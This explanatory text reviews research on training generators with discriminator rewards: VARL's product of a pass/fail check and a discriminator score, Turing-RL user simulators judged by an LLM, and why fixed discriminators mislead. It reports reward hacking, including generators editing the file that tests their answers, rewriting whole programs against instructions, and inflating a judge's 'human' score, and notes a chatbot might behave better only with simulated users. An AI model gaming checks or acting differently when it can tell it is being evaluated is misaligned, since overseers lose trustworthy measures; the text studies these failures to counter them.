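GANs and distilled students are trained to resemble what they imitate, whether or not their output is correct. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, a method that combines resemblance with correctness by multiplying two numbers to get the reward. The first is 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. The second is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations, which are usually written by humans.

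The discriminator trains only on generated answers that pass the checker, because its scores for the others never affect the reward. This also stops it from relying on errors that the checker already catches, so it has to learn differences in how correct answers are written. Damani and colleagues show that the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely the generator matches the demonstrations.

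They tested VARL on three tasks:

- *Fixing bugs.* The check was a set of unit tests, and accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. A generator trained only on the tests did about as well but rewrote whole programs, even though its instructions said not to. VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers.
- *Writing stories.* A language model served as the checker by comparing each story with a human one. The share of wins rose from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the final judge. Training on the checker alone did slightly better, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.
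- *Solving number puzzles with a flawed checker.* The generator could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and cheated 1% of the time. All the versions trained on the checker without a discriminator cheated more than 96% of the time.

Cheating briefly increased during VARL's training on the puzzles, then fell back. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the generator. The demonstrations in this task came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them also contained cheating. VARL may therefore not prevent cheating if it is common in the demonstrations.

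When the discriminator received the full text of the stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues got steadier training by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead, but they still list instability among the method's limitations.

### Rewarding a model for passing as a person

A large language model can act as the discriminator without special training. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5 as the judge in a Turing test. Their method, Turing-RL, trains a generator to write what a particular person might say next in a chat with an AI system or a Reddit discussion.

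For each reply, the judge receives the person's earlier messages, the current conversation, the real reply and the generated one, in random order. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply is more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the generated reply is. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 was a response to reward hacking. In early experiments, the generator learned to write replies that the judge scored as substantially "more human" than the person's own. The cap doesn't remove this incentive entirely, because a score of 4 already means that the judge rates the two replies as equally human, and a 5 still brings a higher reward.

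Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, Qwen3 8B, on real replies, then trained it with GRPO on four candidates at a time. They added a penalty for replies much longer or shorter than the real one. One comparison system, Sim-RL, got a reward for matching the content of the real reply instead.

People then tried to pick the real reply from each pair. The 360 participants gave 600 judgments for each system and type of conversation. The table shows how often they picked the generated reply, with 95% intervals.

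| System | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Sim-RL | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chat, Turing-RL did significantly better than fine-tuning (p = 0.044) and Sim-RL (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat fine-tuning (p = 0.0095) but did no better than Sim-RL. The training therefore made the text seem more human to people as well as to the judge.

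Even with the cap, people preferred the generated chat replies slightly more often than chance (the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.62), so the imitation isn't perfect. GPT-4.5 had the same problem to a greater degree in the Turing test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that matching content doesn't make replies more human-like. Results from their automatic judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, support this, but the human results on Reddit don't, since Sim-RL raised the win rate there from 0.41 to 0.52. Turing-RL's replies were about as similar to the real ones as Sim-RL's, so training for human-likeness didn't appear to reduce content similarity.

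Wang and colleagues also compared people with Sonnet as judges, using 50 target users for each type of conversation and the majority vote of about six people. In most conditions, Sonnet identified the real reply at least as often as people did. The two were about equal on Turing-RL's chat replies. Turing-RL's replies were the hardest for both to detect. The comparison slightly favored Sonnet, because they left out cases where it gave a neutral 4, while people had to choose. Reddit was harder for people, who took about 48% longer per word.

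These win rates don't measure adversarial success, because neither Qwen3.5 nor Sonnet had trained on the simulator's replies and could learn what Turing-RL does too often. A trained discriminator might still identify most of the replies, as Pagan and colleagues' discriminator did with the output of fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses, and they offer the human results as partial reassurance.

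### Which classifier, and trained on what?

A judge that compares single replies has a flaw that more careful prompting can't fix. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), if a judge considers some replies more human-like than others, a generator scores best by always giving the reply it rates most human-like. Real people give varied replies, so they score lower on average than that generator.

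Kang and colleagues propose solving this with a classifier that trains on samples from both distributions and retrains after every update to the generator. They leave testing it to future work.

They would also give the classifier a language model's full internal state rather than vectors that represent only what a text means, because *how* people say something reveals their emotions and beliefs. This could also help when developers train a chatbot with simulated users. If the chatbot can tell them from real users, it may learn to behave better only with the simulated ones. A classifier built on the chatbot's own internal state would help remove any differences the chatbot could use to tell them apart.

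Damani and colleagues made the opposite choice and hid details such as length from their discriminator. That makes sense if the goal is better stories, which don't need to match human stories in length, but a simulated population should also reproduce how much people write.

The other problem is training data. Kang and colleagues expect that a classifier would need a very large dataset to further improve language models that haven't been tuned to follow instructions, because these models already imitate people closely by some measures. In their experiments, such models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, where 1 means identical distributions. MAUVE may understate the remaining gap, though, since Pagan and colleagues' discriminators needed only social media posts to detect most output from models of this kind.

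### Why a target stops being a good measure

A score can match people's judgments on ordinary text for reasons that stop holding during training. Among answers of normal length, the longer one is often more complete, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher will often be right. Once the generator learns to pad its answers up to the length limit, longer answers are no longer better, but the reward model still scores them higher. Its agreement with people on the original answers doesn't carry over to the answers that training produces.

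When asked "Are you coming tonight?", people say "yes" 40% of the time and the model says it 80% of the time, so the best discriminator labels "yes" as generated and the other two possible replies as human. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can have every reply labeled human by always saying "no".

| Generator | Adversarial success, old discriminator | Adversarial success, best new discriminator |
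|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always "no" | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Same probabilities as people | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The generator's text has become less like human writing, even though the old discriminator scores it much higher. A new discriminator would show this immediately.

A discriminator that keeps training would also catch the trick, but its accuracy is still a poor final score. The two networks train against each other, so an accuracy near 50% may only mean that the discriminator has not kept up with the generator. Developers may even limit the discriminator's strength. Chi and colleagues found that a larger discriminator produced worse students, because training works best when the two networks are evenly matched. A judge for the finished generator, however, should be as strong as possible.

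The evaluator therefore has to freeze the generator and train a new discriminator from scratch on new outputs. Using a different type of classifier is safer, because the generator may have learned to avoid the clues the first type detects.
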